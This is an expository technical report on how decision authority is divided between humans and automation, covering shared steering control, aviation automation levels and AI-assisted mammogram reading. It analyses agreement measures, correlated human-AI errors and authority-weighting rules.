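# Shifting decision authority to automation when it agrees with the human, and what happens when they conflict

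## Background: two decision-makers and one action

A driver and an automatic steering controller can both turn the same steering wheel, the driver by hand and the controller with a motor. The wheel's resulting position determines where the car goes. For most of a trip, the two steer toward nearly the same path, so it hardly matters which has more influence over the wheel. When they occasionally steer toward different paths, something has to determine which one the car follows. The same problem arises on flight decks, and in hospitals where a doctor and a computer program both examine an X-ray. One family of solutions gives the machine more authority as long as its choices match the person's, and returns the decision to a human when they conflict. Engineers call the machine the automation, whether it is a simple steering controller or an AI system that reads medical images.

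In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 drivers in this position in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. The car held its speed at 50 km/h, so the drivers could only steer. Each drive covered about 1.4 km of two-lane country road in a little over 100 seconds, with slower vehicles to overtake and oncoming traffic to avoid. The controller followed a recorded path that avoided the other vehicles, except at one point in every automated drive, where the path led into a motorcyclist. No warning sounded, but the experimenters had told the drivers that the system might misjudge objects and that they had to step in when it behaved unsafely.

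The driver and the automation agree when their choices match within a stated tolerance. They conflict when their choices differ by more than that and cannot both be carried out. In the Delft simulator, the motorcyclist's safety depended on the driver starting a conflict and overriding the automation.

### Authority, control, ability and responsibility

Decision authority is the power to make one's own choice prevail when the other party chooses differently. Control is carrying out the action, so whoever is turning the wheel has control. Ability is having the skill, information and time to act well. Responsibility means answering for the result.

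Ability, authority, control and responsibility often sit with different people. When a co-pilot flies an airliner, the co-pilot has control, but the captain has authority because they can take over at any time. The captain usually also bears responsibility for an accident, though the co-pilot may well be better at flying that particular approach. In a fair design, nobody has more authority than their ability covers or more responsibility than their authority covers.

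Partly automated cars strain that rule. Most driving automation on sale is what the engineering body SAE calls Level 2, meaning that the system steers and manages speed while the driver supervises. George and colleagues point out that the driver of such a car stays legally responsible while doing much less of the driving, and that people who only watch grow less vigilant and react more slowly. The driver keeps the authority to overrule the car but becomes less able to use it in time.

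### Shared and traded control

Human and automation share control when they act on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they take turns having full control. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes three kinds of shared control. The computer may extend what a person can do, as power steering does. It may reduce the person's effort, as a lane-keeping system does when it detects the white lines and adds torque to hold the car near the middle of the lane. Or the two may split the job, with the driver steering while the computer holds the speed.

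Inagaki uses flying as an example of trading control. Pilots usually handle both lateral and vertical navigation during takeoff. During the climb they may leave vertical navigation to the automation, in cruise they often hand over both, and during descent they may take one back.

In the Delft simulator's traded mode, if the driver's torque on the wheel passed 0.2 newton-metres, roughly the effect of a small apple hanging from the rim, the automation's torque dropped to zero and the driver steered alone. Once the driver's torque had stayed below the threshold for more than a second, the automation's torque rose gradually until the automation had full control or the driver pushed again. Under this rule, low torque counts as agreement, even when the driver has stopped looking at the road. George and colleagues describe the driver and the automation as trading authority, but on the stricter definition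 they mostly trade control, since the driver can always override the automation by pushing on the wheel.

Abbink, Mulder and Boer's *Haptic shared control* (2011) defines the term as an arrangement in which human and automation both exert forces on one control device, whose position remains the direct input to the machine. In a car, the device is the steering wheel. A common design, which the paper takes from work by Griffiths and Gillespie, acts like a spring between the wheel and a moving "home" angle that the automation computes from the car's position in its lane. The driver feels almost no force when steering as the automation would, and a pull toward the home angle otherwise.

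The stiffness of that virtual spring sets how much authority the automation has, which Abbink and colleagues call the level of haptic authority. The driver steers manually when the stiffness is zero, but if it is high enough, the driver can no longer turn the wheel against the motor and the car is in effect automatic. As long as designers keep the motor's force below what a person can exert, the driver can still overpower it, though it takes effort.

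In experiments that Abbink and colleagues review, haptic guidance helped drivers when the automation's path was right and hindered them when it was wrong. In Griffiths and Gillespie's tests, the guidance improved lane following by at least 30% and reduced visual demand on the driver by about 29%. But when objects in the middle of the path forced drivers to leave it, those with guidance worked harder and hit more objects than those steering by themselves. The more the two torques opposed each other, the less the Delft drivers felt that the car had understood their intentions, though George and colleagues treat these results, from 24 people aged 23 to 36, as preliminary.

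In *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, a review of more than 200 works, Wang, Na and colleagues (2020) note that shared control has no single definition across fields, and their own introduction swaps the terms "shared" and "traded". They also cover systems in which the driver and the automation do not both apply force to the steering wheel. In these systems, a computer blends the two commands using an authority weight, λ, which is the human's share on a scale from 0 to 1.

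### Fixed and changing authority

A designer can permanently assign each task to the human or the machine. The traditional way is to compare their strengths, and the best-known comparison is a list edited by Paul Fitts in 1951. In that list, people are better at judgement and improvisation, and machines are better at speed, force and tireless repetition. Inagaki objects that the same party may not always be better at a task. An operator who outperforms the machine in the first hour may do worse than it after a long shift or under time pressure. The designer therefore also has to consider when each should do the task.

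The allocation of functions between human and machine is dynamic if it can change during operation, and adaptive if it changes by a criterion tied to performance, safety or workload. Inagaki illustrates the difference with a story about a landing. A crew has set up an automatic landing on one runway when strong winds lead the controller to send them to the opposite end, which lacks the equipment for automatic landings. The pilots switch off the autopilot and fly a stressful approach over mountains by hand. The function has moved from machine to human, so the allocation is dynamic, but it is not adaptive because the pilots took over for lack of equipment rather than because they would fly the approach better.

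In haptic steering, a system can shift authority simply by changing the stiffness of the spring. In *Haptic shared steering control with an adaptive level of authority*, Zwaan, Petermeijer and Abbink (2019) based authority on the time left before the car would cross a lane line. Abbink and colleagues describe a flight-simulator design, borrowed from horse riding, that shifts authority to the pilot after sustained disagreement. Under "loose reins", the automation holds the controls stiffly around its preferred angle. If the pilot keeps pushing firmly against it, the system changes to "tight reins", which lowers the stiffness and gives the pilot most of the authority.

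It also matters who starts a transfer, because a driver who takes control from the automation is usually ready to steer, while one who is handed control may not be. Lu and de Winter (2015), in *A review and framework of control authority transitions in automated driving*, sort transfers by who initiates them and who is in control afterwards. They suspect that most simulator experiments on transfers study the case where the automation hands over control because the driver may not be ready. A rule that returns the decision to the human in a conflict can produce either kind of transfer, depending on whether the person or the machine detects the conflict first.

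### Where the idea comes from

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank were working on remote-controlled undersea vehicles when they drew up a scale for dividing decisions between person and computer. It appears in Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, and most later work uses some version of it. The simplified form that Inagaki reproduces has ten levels of automation:

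| Level | What the computer does |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Nothing; the human does it all |
| 2 | Lists every option |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the human approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the human vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human on request |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the human |
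| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to the human |

The collision-avoidance system in airliners is at level 4. When it advises the pilots to climb, they should begin within five seconds, but they may disregard the advice if they are sure it is wrong. Inagaki draws the line for human authority between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the machine acts only after a person agrees, but at level 6 it acts unless the person objects, so it will go ahead if they are busy, confused or asleep. A single machine can operate at different levels for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Disputes over decision authority mostly concern the last two functions.

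Adaptive automation, in which authority shifts as conditions change, grew out of conflicts between pilots and computers. Inagaki traces it to a project on artificial intelligence in the cockpit that the US Air Force sponsored at the University of Illinois in 1974. The investigators had focused on getting the technology to work and had given little thought to how pilots would deal with it. They then encountered situations where the pilot and the computer chose reasonable but incompatible courses of action. William Rouse, whom Inagaki quotes, recalled that this led the group to question why a task should belong strictly to either the pilot or the computer when both could often do it acceptably.

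Most of the triggers that researchers later developed depend on something other than agreement. Some systems shift tasks when a defined critical event occurs. Others measure the operator's workload, for instance through heart rate or pupil size, and others use a model to predict when the operator will be overloaded. In Inagaki's survey, the trigger closest to an agreement rule uses a type of model that infers the operator's intent. The model compares the operator's actions first with stored scripts and then with plans that serve known goals, and it sends actions that match neither one to an error monitor. But it is comparing those actions with what a competent operator might be doing, and the machine need not have made a choice of its own.

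In aviation, who should have final authority became a matter of principle. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA report, starts from the premise that the human operator must be in command, because the pilot carries the ultimate responsibility for the flight. It follows that the pilot must be involved, informed and able to monitor the automation, which must behave predictably. Some researchers in the field have criticized this principle. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that whether the human should have final authority depends on the context, because people have limited capabilities and sometimes too little time.

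### Two readers and one mammogram

Breast screening involves the same problem at a slower pace. Readers examine a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and decide whether the woman should come back for further tests. *Breast screening*, the UK guidance for image readers, requires two readers to judge every mammogram in the National Health Service programme. Almost any two qualified readers may form a pair, though ideally an inexperienced reader works with an experienced one. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, a general term for any procedure that turns two choices into one action. A third reader who arbitrates alone must be at consultant level. *Breast screening* (2016), an earlier UK document that has since been withdrawn, allowed either a single arbitrator or a small panel to decide.

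The European Commission's guideline evidence pools three studies of single and double reading, with 252,240 participants. About seven of every 1,000 women screened have cancer. Double reading with consensus or arbitration finds about six of those seven cancers and single reading about five, though the margins of error overlap. Double reading takes a second expert's time on every image, and most images show nothing wrong. It is therefore tempting to replace one reader with an AI system and keep human arbitration for disagreements.

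Double reading differs from driving with a steering controller in two ways. First, the arbiter can be a third person with no stake in either reading, whereas a driver who disagrees with the controller is one of the two parties and also decides the outcome. Second, agreement does not always settle a case. Under the withdrawn *Arbitration guidance*, a service could also send mammograms to arbitration when both readers had seen an abnormality. A mammogram that both readers pass as normal ordinarily gets no third reading.

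### The scheme and its question

While the automation's choices match the human's, authority moves to the automation. When the two conflict, a human decides.

Authority is the power to prevail over a different choice, so while the human and the automation choose the same action, the outcome is the same whoever holds it. Taken literally, the scheme gives the automation authority only while it has no use for it, and withdraws it at the first conflict. Work does shift to the automation during agreement, which saves effort when the driver relaxes their grip or the second radiologist reads something else.

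When the human and the automation conflict, the outcome depends largely on how the human takes back control. If a light push on the wheel is enough, the human never lost authority, but may have stopped watching and push too late. If the automation's resistance at the wheel has stiffened during a long period of agreement, the automation has real authority in the conflict, gained on stretches of road where the driver would have steered the same way. Some errors never reach the human for a decision because they cause no conflict. When driver and controller both overlook a motorcyclist, or two readers both miss the same tumour, the scheme counts their agreement in the automation's favour.

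## Agreement: how it is measured and what it proves

A scheme that shifts authority to the automation when it agrees with the human needs a way to detect agreement. Engineers usually infer it from actions, such as the torque each applies to a steering wheel or the verdict each records on an X-ray. But their actions can match even when their goals differ or both are wrong.

### Actions, goals and reasons

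Suppose a driver wants to turn left into a side road just where the main road begins to bend left, while the automation is following the main road. For a second or so, both turn the wheel to the left with similar force. They agree in action but not in goal, and the difference only appears once the car is at the junction, when the driver keeps turning and the automation starts to straighten the wheel.

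Steering systems rarely have direct access to a driver's goal, so designers infer it from force. Nguyen, Rath and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Machine Shared Driving Control for Semi-Autonomous Vehicles Using Level of Cooperativeness*, assume that the driver and the automation have the same objective when their torques point the same way. Torques can also oppose each other when the objective is the same. For example, a driver who cuts a corner slightly pushes against automation that holds the middle of the lane, though the goal of both is to get round the bend in that lane.

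Agreement on reasons is a stricter test than agreement on verdicts. Two readers may recall the same woman after a mammogram because they saw suspicious spots in different places. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) compared a commercial AI program with 1,258 readers from the UK's screening programme on a set of difficult test cases. In one case, the program scored a breast with an 8 mm cancer 47 out of 100, far above its recall threshold of 10, but its marks missed the tumour. Of the 648 people who read the case, 238 marked the tumour and recalled the woman. If only verdicts were counted, the program would agree with those 238 readers, although a doctor planning a biopsy would get a different location from the program than from them.

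Such mismatches were rare in that test set, affecting five of 318 breasts with cancer, but they are much more common among cancers that are hard to see. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) ran a Google AI system on past mammograms from two London centres, covering about 45,600 women whose later diagnoses were known. The system flagged 27% of cases with interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after a clear result. This fell to 16% when its mark had to lie on the cancer. For cancers found at the next round, three years later, the figures were 29% and 15%. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reports a similar pattern for three-dimensional mammograms. Of 46 interval cancers, an AI model located 16 correctly and marked the wrong place in 11.

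### Active agreement and silence

A person agrees actively when they make their own choice and it matches the automation's, and only by default when they do nothing to oppose it. In breast screening, this difference seldom affects the measurement because each reader has to record a verdict. Drivers don't record a verdict, so a system like the Delft simulator's traded mode has to treat a lack of torque as agreement.

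*Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status* (2015) assesses the state of the partnership by whether the intentions of driver and automation are consistent and which of them holds the initiative. These criteria distinguish a driver who leads while the automation follows from one who lets the automation lead.

*Simultaneous Achievement of Driver Assistance and Skill Development* (2019) uses pseudo-work, which multiplies a party's torque by the car's sideways velocity and averages the result over the last few moments. The value is positive when a party pushes the way the car is moving, negative when it resists, and close to zero when it contributes nothing. Driver and automation each have their own value, so a passive driver can be identified by a value near zero while the automation's is positive. Pseudo-work cannot distinguish a content driver from a distracted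 one, because both may leave the wheel alone. To tell them apart, a system would need other evidence, such as where the driver is looking.

### Measures of agreement

For discrete decisions, the usual measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases on which both parties give the same answer. One of the two centres that Warren and colleagues studied sends a mammogram to arbitration only when its readers differ. Two human readers disagreed there on 3.9% of cases, while a human and the AI system disagreed on 9.4%.

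A high agreement rate means little when nearly every case has the same right answer. About seven of every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, so two readers who called every mammogram normal without looking would agree 100% of the time, be right more than 99% of the time, and miss every cancer. Agreement on the women who have cancer is far more informative, but nobody can calculate it until the diagnoses are known.

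For continuous tasks such as steering, the natural measure is the distance between the two intended paths. Researchers can get the automation's path from its software, but they need a substitute for the driver's. George and colleagues measured the root-mean-square distance between the car's actual path and the automation's planned one over a whole drive. A driver who lets the automation do everything scores zero, as does one who would have chosen the same path. *Impedance Modulation for Negotiating Control Authority in a Haptic Shared Control Paradigm* (2020) compares the driver's and the automation's intended steering angles. It treats the two as cooperating when both angles have the same sign, meaning that they point to the same side, and it uses the difference in torque as the size of the conflict. This works in the paper's simulations, where the modeller sets the driver's intended angle,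 but the system in a real car would have to estimate it.

Torque is easier to measure, and Nguyen and colleagues build their cooperativeness index from it. The index multiplies the driver's torque, T_d, by the automation's torque, T_a, at each moment and adds up the products over a time window of length τ:

CI(τ) = ∫₀^τ T_d(t) · T_a(t) dt

If both parties push the same way, their torques have the same sign, so the product is positive and the index rises. The product is negative and the index falls if they push in opposite directions, and the product is zero if either applies no torque. *Composite Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control of Co-Driving Vehicles* (2025) uses a version with steering inputs instead of torques and a sliding time window. Both papers use the index to set the balance of authority between driver and automation.

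The window makes the index steadier but slower to respond. Suppose the driver applies 1 newton-metre (N·m) and the automation 2 N·m in the same direction, and the window covers the last two seconds. The index is then 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. If the driver then sees an obstacle and applies 1 N·m the other way, the index takes one second to fall to zero because the window still contains the earlier agreement. A one-second window would halve that delay but react more to brief jolts and sensor noise.

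Allowing for noise adds further delay. Nguyen and colleagues found that noise or sensor drift can lower the index even when the two parties have the same objective. To avoid false alarms, they class the pair as "non-cooperative" only when the index drops below −3, a value they chose by experiment, and as "fully cooperative" whenever it is higher. (They give this limit in units of torque product, without the time unit, and also compare it with the product at single moments. This report applies it to the index.) In the example, the index reaches −3 after 1.75 seconds, by which time a car at 50 km/h has travelled about 24 metres. A driver who objected more gently, with 0.5 N·m, would bring the index no lower than −2, so the system would class that driver as fully cooperative for as long as the disagreement lasted.

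The same rule counts a driver with no hands on the wheel as agreeing, because the index is then zero, which is above −3. In the main test that Nguyen and colleagues report, the driver's steering power, calculated from the square of the torque, was about 4% of the automation's, and the index never crossed the limit. The driver in all their tests was a mathematical model, so it could not lose concentration. The limit also seems to suit only certain conditions. On a simulated road with half the grip, the index fell to between −13 and −15 under the same controller.

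George and colleagues instead applied a threshold to the torques, counting opposing torques as conflict only above 0.2 N·m. In an exploratory analysis of 24 people, drivers in the shared mode who had more conflict tended to report more control over the car, which suggests that conflict is not always unwelcome.

### Two judges and a yes-or-no question

Agreement, however well measured, is a reason to rely on the automation only if the human and the automation are likely to be right when they agree. A simple model shows when they are. In it, a human and an automation answer the same yes-or-no question many times. The human is right 90% of the time and the automation 95%. Their errors are independent, meaning that an error by one doesn't change the chance of an error by the other.

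Multiplying these rates gives the probability of each of the four possible outcomes. Both are right in 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of cases and both are wrong in 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%. The human alone is right in 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5%, and the automation alone in 0.10 × 0.95 = 9.5%. With only two possible answers, the human and the automation give the same answer when both are wrong, so they agree in 86% of cases and conflict in the other 14%.

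Agreement is very good evidence here that an answer is right. The human and the automation agree in 86% of cases and are both wrong in only 0.5%, so agreed answers are wrong about 0.6% of the time, far less often than either party alone. In the 14% of cases where they conflict, the human is right 32% of the time (4.5 of the 14 percentage points).

If the human's answer is used in every conflict, the pair is right in 85.5% + 4.5% = 90% of cases, the same as the human alone. This would be true whatever the numbers, because the human's answer stands in every case. The automation may have saved someone else's time, as when it replaces a second radiologist, but it has not prevented any errors. Using the automation's answer in every conflict gives 95%, and tossing a coin gives 92.5%. Conflicts make up 14% of cases, and to match the automation alone, an arbiter has to be right in 9.5 of those 14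 points, or about 68% of conflicts. A perfect arbiter would bring the pair to 99.5%.

In a second situation, both accuracies stay the same, but the human and the automation err together on 4% of cases. This could happen if some images are hard to read, or if fog obscures the road for both driver and camera. The human still errs on 10% of cases, so 6% are errors by the human alone. The automation errs alone on 1%. The table compares the two situations over 1,000 cases.

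| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 855 | 890 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 40 |
| Only the human right | 45 | 10 |
| Only the automation right | 95 | 60 |
| Agreement rate | 86% | 93% |
| Errors among agreed cases | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| Human right in a conflict | 32% | 14% |
| Accuracy if the human wins every conflict | 90% | 90% |
| Arbiter's success rate needed to match the automation | 68% | 86% |
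| Accuracy with a perfect arbiter | 99.5% | 96% |

The pair with shared errors agrees more often and is more dangerous to rely on. Eight times as many errors pass without a conflict, so they never reach an arbiter who could catch them. There are fewer conflicts, and the human is wrong in a larger share of them. Giving automation more authority the more it agrees with the human would therefore give the most authority to the automation whose mistakes the human is least likely to notice.

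The general formula appears in work on combining computer classifiers. Wu, Lawhern and colleagues (2018), in *Agreement Rate Initialized Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Ensemble Classifier Aggregation*, write the agreement rate a of two judges as

a = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂

where e₁ and e₂ are their individual error rates and e₁₂ is the rate at which both err on the same case. With the error rates fixed at 10% and 5%, the formula becomes a = 85% + 2e₁₂. Agreement can then rise only if shared errors rise. Each additional shared error turns two conflicts into agreements, one where both parties are now wrong and one where both are now right. At the lower end of the range, the parties never err together, agree 85% of the time and are always right when they do. At the upper end, the human repeats every one of the automation's errors, and the two agree 95% of the time.

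Agreement also rises when either party becomes more accurate, which is why it looks like a sign of quality. Suppose that in a second pair, the human is right 95% of the time, the automation is right 97.8% of the time, and their errors are independent. They would also agree on 93% of cases, but only about 0.1% of their agreed answers would be wrong, compared with 4.3% for the pair with shared errors. The agreement rate alone is therefore not enough to tell the two pairs apart.

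The agreement rate becomes more useful once someone has measured the human's accuracy separately. If the human is right 90% of the time, a perfect automation would agree with them in exactly 90% of cases. Any agreement beyond that must come from shared mistakes. By the formula, if the two agree more often than the human is right, the human also makes more than half of the automation's errors. In the example with shared errors, agreement is 93%, and the human also makes four of every five of the automation's errors.

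Computer scientists use agreement between classifiers to estimate their accuracy without an answer key. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) starts from the intuition that classifiers are more likely to be correct when they agree. It also uses logical constraints, such as the rule that two categories cannot both apply, to detect that at least one classifier must be wrong. On four real data sets, the estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracy.

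Wu and colleagues estimate classifiers' error rates from how often they agree, assuming independent errors and solving one equation for each pair. Three classifiers give three equations for three unknown error rates, but a human and an automation give only one equation for two unknowns. Even if their errors were independent, years of data on how often a driver and a steering controller agree would therefore not show how accurate either one is.

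Independence is also hard to satisfy. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) requires it to hold separately for each true answer. Among women with cancer, for instance, one reader's miss must not make the other's more likely, and the same must be true of false alarms among women without cancer. The paper suggests that this may be nearly true of advisers who have not communicated, or of algorithms with different designs or sources of information. A radiologist and an AI program work very differently, but they look at the same X-ray, so they may still make some of the same errors.

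### How often humans and AI err together

The broadest recent evidence comes from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which tested people and AI models on 3,957 questions covering tasks such as checking facts, spotting deception and judging whether an AI agent's plan was safe. Groups of three people, deciding by the most common answer, were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet. Only the humans were right on 12.7% of questions, only the model was right on 15.5%, and both were wrong on 22%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 13%.

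The researchers express this overlap as a correlation, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means that both parties always err on the same questions. The correlation was 0.41 between human and model errors and 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini, so a person was a more independent check on a model than another model was. The accuracy figures are low because the researchers deliberately picked tasks that models found hard, and the overlap might be different on routine work. Some questions had more than two possible answers, so two wrong answers were not always the same.

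In forecasting, the overlap between human and model errors varies widely by task. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, but only 0.22 for predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. The 0.96 may overstate how similar their judgements are, because much of the human error on ForecastBench was systematic, and a simple recalibration cut the human forecasters' squared error by about 70%. Byun and Wilder also tried prompts that told the model to correct for human mistakes or to argue against the obvious answer. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task turned the correlation negative.

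They also work out how much shared error a person can afford when they do not know exactly how good the AI is. In their model, the person starts from their own estimate and can adjust it towards the AI's. Some adjustment is guaranteed to help only if

γ < δ × (noise share of the human's estimate)

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the human's and the AI's errors (how strongly they move together), δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's estimate and the truth, and the noise share is the fraction of the variation in the human's estimates that is error. If δ is 0.5 and a fifth of the variation is error, γ has to stay below 0.1. If the human improves until only a tenth is error, the limit drops to 0.05. So the better the person's own judgement, the less shared error it takes to make the AI's estimate useless as a safe guide. The limit applies because the person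 doesn't know how good the AI is. Someone who knew exactly how both estimates relate to the truth could benefit from any new information in the AI's.

In mammography, researchers can check shared errors against later diagnoses. Taib and colleagues tested an AI program that failed to locate 13 of 328 cancers. The median share of human readers who also got those 13 wrong was 62.6%, compared with an average of about 17% for all the cancers. The sample is small, and the readers had no earlier images for comparison, as they usually would in a clinic. But the size of the gap suggests that the same cancers are hard for both the program and human readers.

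Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, scored mammograms from just over a million past Norwegian screenings with an AI system and asked what would happen if it cleared the 70% of examinations with the lowest risk scores. That group contained 1.8% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but 34.5% of the interval cancers. If the system cleared 90%, the figures would be 7.1% and 61.6%. Most of the cancers the system would miss are ones that radiologists also did not find, so counting only the cancers they found makes the system look very safe.

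These counts can be put directly into the two-judge model. Of 7,789 cancers, the screening programme missed 1,812 (23%), and the AI system at the 70% setting would have missed 732 (9%). If their errors were independent, about 170 cancers would have been missed by both. The actual number was 625, a correlation of about 0.47. Part of this overlap is unavoidable, because some interval cancers leave no trace on the earlier image. In the review of 46 interval cancers on three-dimensional mammograms, radiologists looking back found nothing visible in 41%. A better reader could not have caught those cancers, although the result for a woman whose cancer is missed by both is the same whether or not it was visible.

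In the London study, pairing a human reader with the AI system led to more disagreements than pairing two humans, but fewer cancers that both missed. At the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, at least one of two human readers flagged 54.7% of all the cancers eventually found, compared with 65.3% for a human and the AI, and conflicts were more than twice as frequent with the AI. The comparison somewhat favours the AI, since interval and next-round cancers are by definition ones that the original human readers, or the arbiters after them, had let pass. Among women without cancer, the share whom both readers cleared fell from 93.6% to 89.9% with the AI, so most of the additional disagreements were false alarms that an arbiter had to resolve.

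Some evidence suggests that humans and AI miss different kinds of cancer. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) found that the cancers an AI program missed had a median size of 9 mm, while those human readers missed had a median size of 21 mm. Calcium deposits of a typically malignant kind were also more common in the cancers that humans missed. However, the study had only 26 cases, which the researchers selected because human and AI had disagreed, so it can describe how their separate errors differ but not how many errors they share.

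Outside ForecastBench, the measured correlations run from about 0.2 to 0.5, which is well short of complete overlap but high enough to matter. Applying a correlation from one task to another is guesswork, but it gives a sense of scale. With a correlation of 0.41, the human and automation in the two-judge model would both be wrong on about 3.2% of cases. They would agree 91% of the time, and about 3.5% of their agreed answers would be wrong, six times the rate under independence.

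Those correlations describe people who reached their own answers without seeing the machine's. Shi and colleagues also had people answer after seeing up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and each with a short rationale. Overall human accuracy hardly changed (62.5% to 61.7%), but accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. In another setup, Gemini split each question into smaller tasks and filled in many of the answers for people to check. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, while accuracy on Gemini's errors fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The researchers caution that these comparisons do not establish that the assistance caused the change. If it did, showing people the machine's answer first would raise the agreement rate partly because people would correct fewer of its errors, which would make them less useful as a second judge.

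## Rules that move authority to the automation

Once a system can measure agreement, it needs a rule that turns the measurement into authority. Such rules are easiest to follow in a car with no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels. A computer reads the driver's steering command, u_h, and the automation's, u_c, and steers the car by a weighted average of the two. Wang and colleagues give the usual formula:

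u = λ·u_h + (1 − λ)·u_c

The driver steers alone at λ = 1, and the automation steers alone at λ = 0. Many robotics papers, including Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues' review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), use the machine's share, α = 1 − λ, in the formula instead.

### Why λ matters only in a conflict

Rearranging the formula gives u = u_c + λ·(u_h − u_c). The weight λ multiplies only the difference between the two commands, so it has no effect when they are the same. If the driver and the automation both command +4°, the car steers at +4° whatever λ is. If they differ by half a degree, moving λ from 0.8 to 0.2 changes the steering angle by only 0.3°.

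Lowering λ during agreement saves the driver effort. Suppose the driver relaxes and commands 0° while the automation still commands +4°. If λ is 0.8, the car steers at 0.8° and drifts off the automation's path unless the driver helps. If λ is 0.2, it steers at 3.2° and needs much less help.

Lowering λ also means the driver starts the next conflict with less authority. Suppose λ has drifted down to 0.2 over a long stretch of agreement, and the driver suddenly steers −6° (left) while the automation holds +4° (right). The command is then 0.2 × (−6) + 0.8 × 4 = +2°, so the car goes right while the driver is steering left. With λ at 0.8, the same two inputs give −4°. At 0.2, the driver would have to steer −16° to straighten the car, and −46° to get the −6° they intended.

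At λ = 0.4, the two commands cancel and the car goes straight ahead. If the driver was trying to pass an obstacle on the left and the automation on the right, the car hits it. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) makes the general point that averaging a safe human path with a safe automated path can produce an unsafe one.

### Steps, curves and games

The simplest way to set λ is a piecewise rule, which uses a different formula in each of several situations. Wang and colleagues describe a design by Jiang and Astolfi in which the situations depend on risk. The vehicle responds only to the human while the human's behaviour is safe, and only to the automation when that behaviour is dangerous. In a zone between the two, a preset law divides control between the human and the automation. Under this rule, a conflict can move authority to the automation rather than back to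 the human, because a driver who disagrees with the automation by steering towards danger loses authority.

Other designs use a smooth curve so that λ does not jump. Sentouh and colleagues, also covered in Wang's review, use an exponential function to turn a driver's drowsiness reading into a continuous weight. Wang and colleagues warn that this type of function, which has 1 − eˣ in the denominator, can cause problems where the denominator changes sign. The logistic curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), avoids this because its denominator is always greater than 1.

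Game-theoretic designs assign each party a penalty, usually for missing its own target and for steering effort, and calculate how each would respond to the other, so they don't need to set a weight directly. In a simple game with the same targets as before (−6° for the driver and +4° for the automation), the two parties' contributions add up to the steering angle. Each party's penalty is the square of the difference between the steering angle and its target, plus the square of its own contribution.

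In a Nash equilibrium, neither party can lower its cost by changing its own contribution alone. Here, the driver contributes about −5.3° and the automation +4.7°, so the car steers at −0.7°. In a cooperative (Pareto) scheme, both parties minimise the sum of the two costs. Each contributes −0.4°, and the car steers at −0.8°. The car takes almost the same course either way, but in the Nash game most of each party's effort goes into cancelling the other's.

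In a Stackelberg game, one party leads and the other responds. *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (Wu, Zhao and Yu, 2025) describes a lane-change system based on such a game, in which the driver leads and the automation follows the driver's intended path. Designers of these games allocate authority by choosing the leader and setting the cost functions, and neither choice has to depend on whether the two parties agree.

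### A controller built on the cooperativeness index

Nguyen and colleagues use their torque-based index of cooperativeness to control a motor on a shared steering wheel. The driver and the motor both apply torque to the wheel, so the software has no λ. Instead, it calculates the torque needed to keep the car in its lane and multiplies that torque by an assistance factor. At a factor of 1, the motor applies the full amount.

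When the index falls below the limit of −3, the controller is meant to cut assistance to a minimum so that the driver dominates. This part of the design follows the scheme because it returns authority to the human in a conflict. But the minimum factor is 0.2, so the motor still pushes against the driver with a fifth of its calculated torque.

Above the limit, the software computes a score for driver activity, from 0 to 1, which rises with both the index and the driver's torque. It then takes the assistance factor from a U-shaped curve. The paper's parameters give these values:

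| Driver activity | Assistance factor |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1.0 |

The curve is based on the idea that drivers need the most help when they are doing very little or are overloaded, so authority doesn't simply rise with agreement. If agreement grows while the driver's torque stays the same, assistance can fall from full to a fifth and then climb back. Nguyen and colleagues describe only the fall when they explain that more cooperation lowers the need for assistance. A driver who lets go of the wheel has an activity score of 0 and gets full assistance, so the automation gains at least as much authority when the driver does nothing as when the driver actively agrees.

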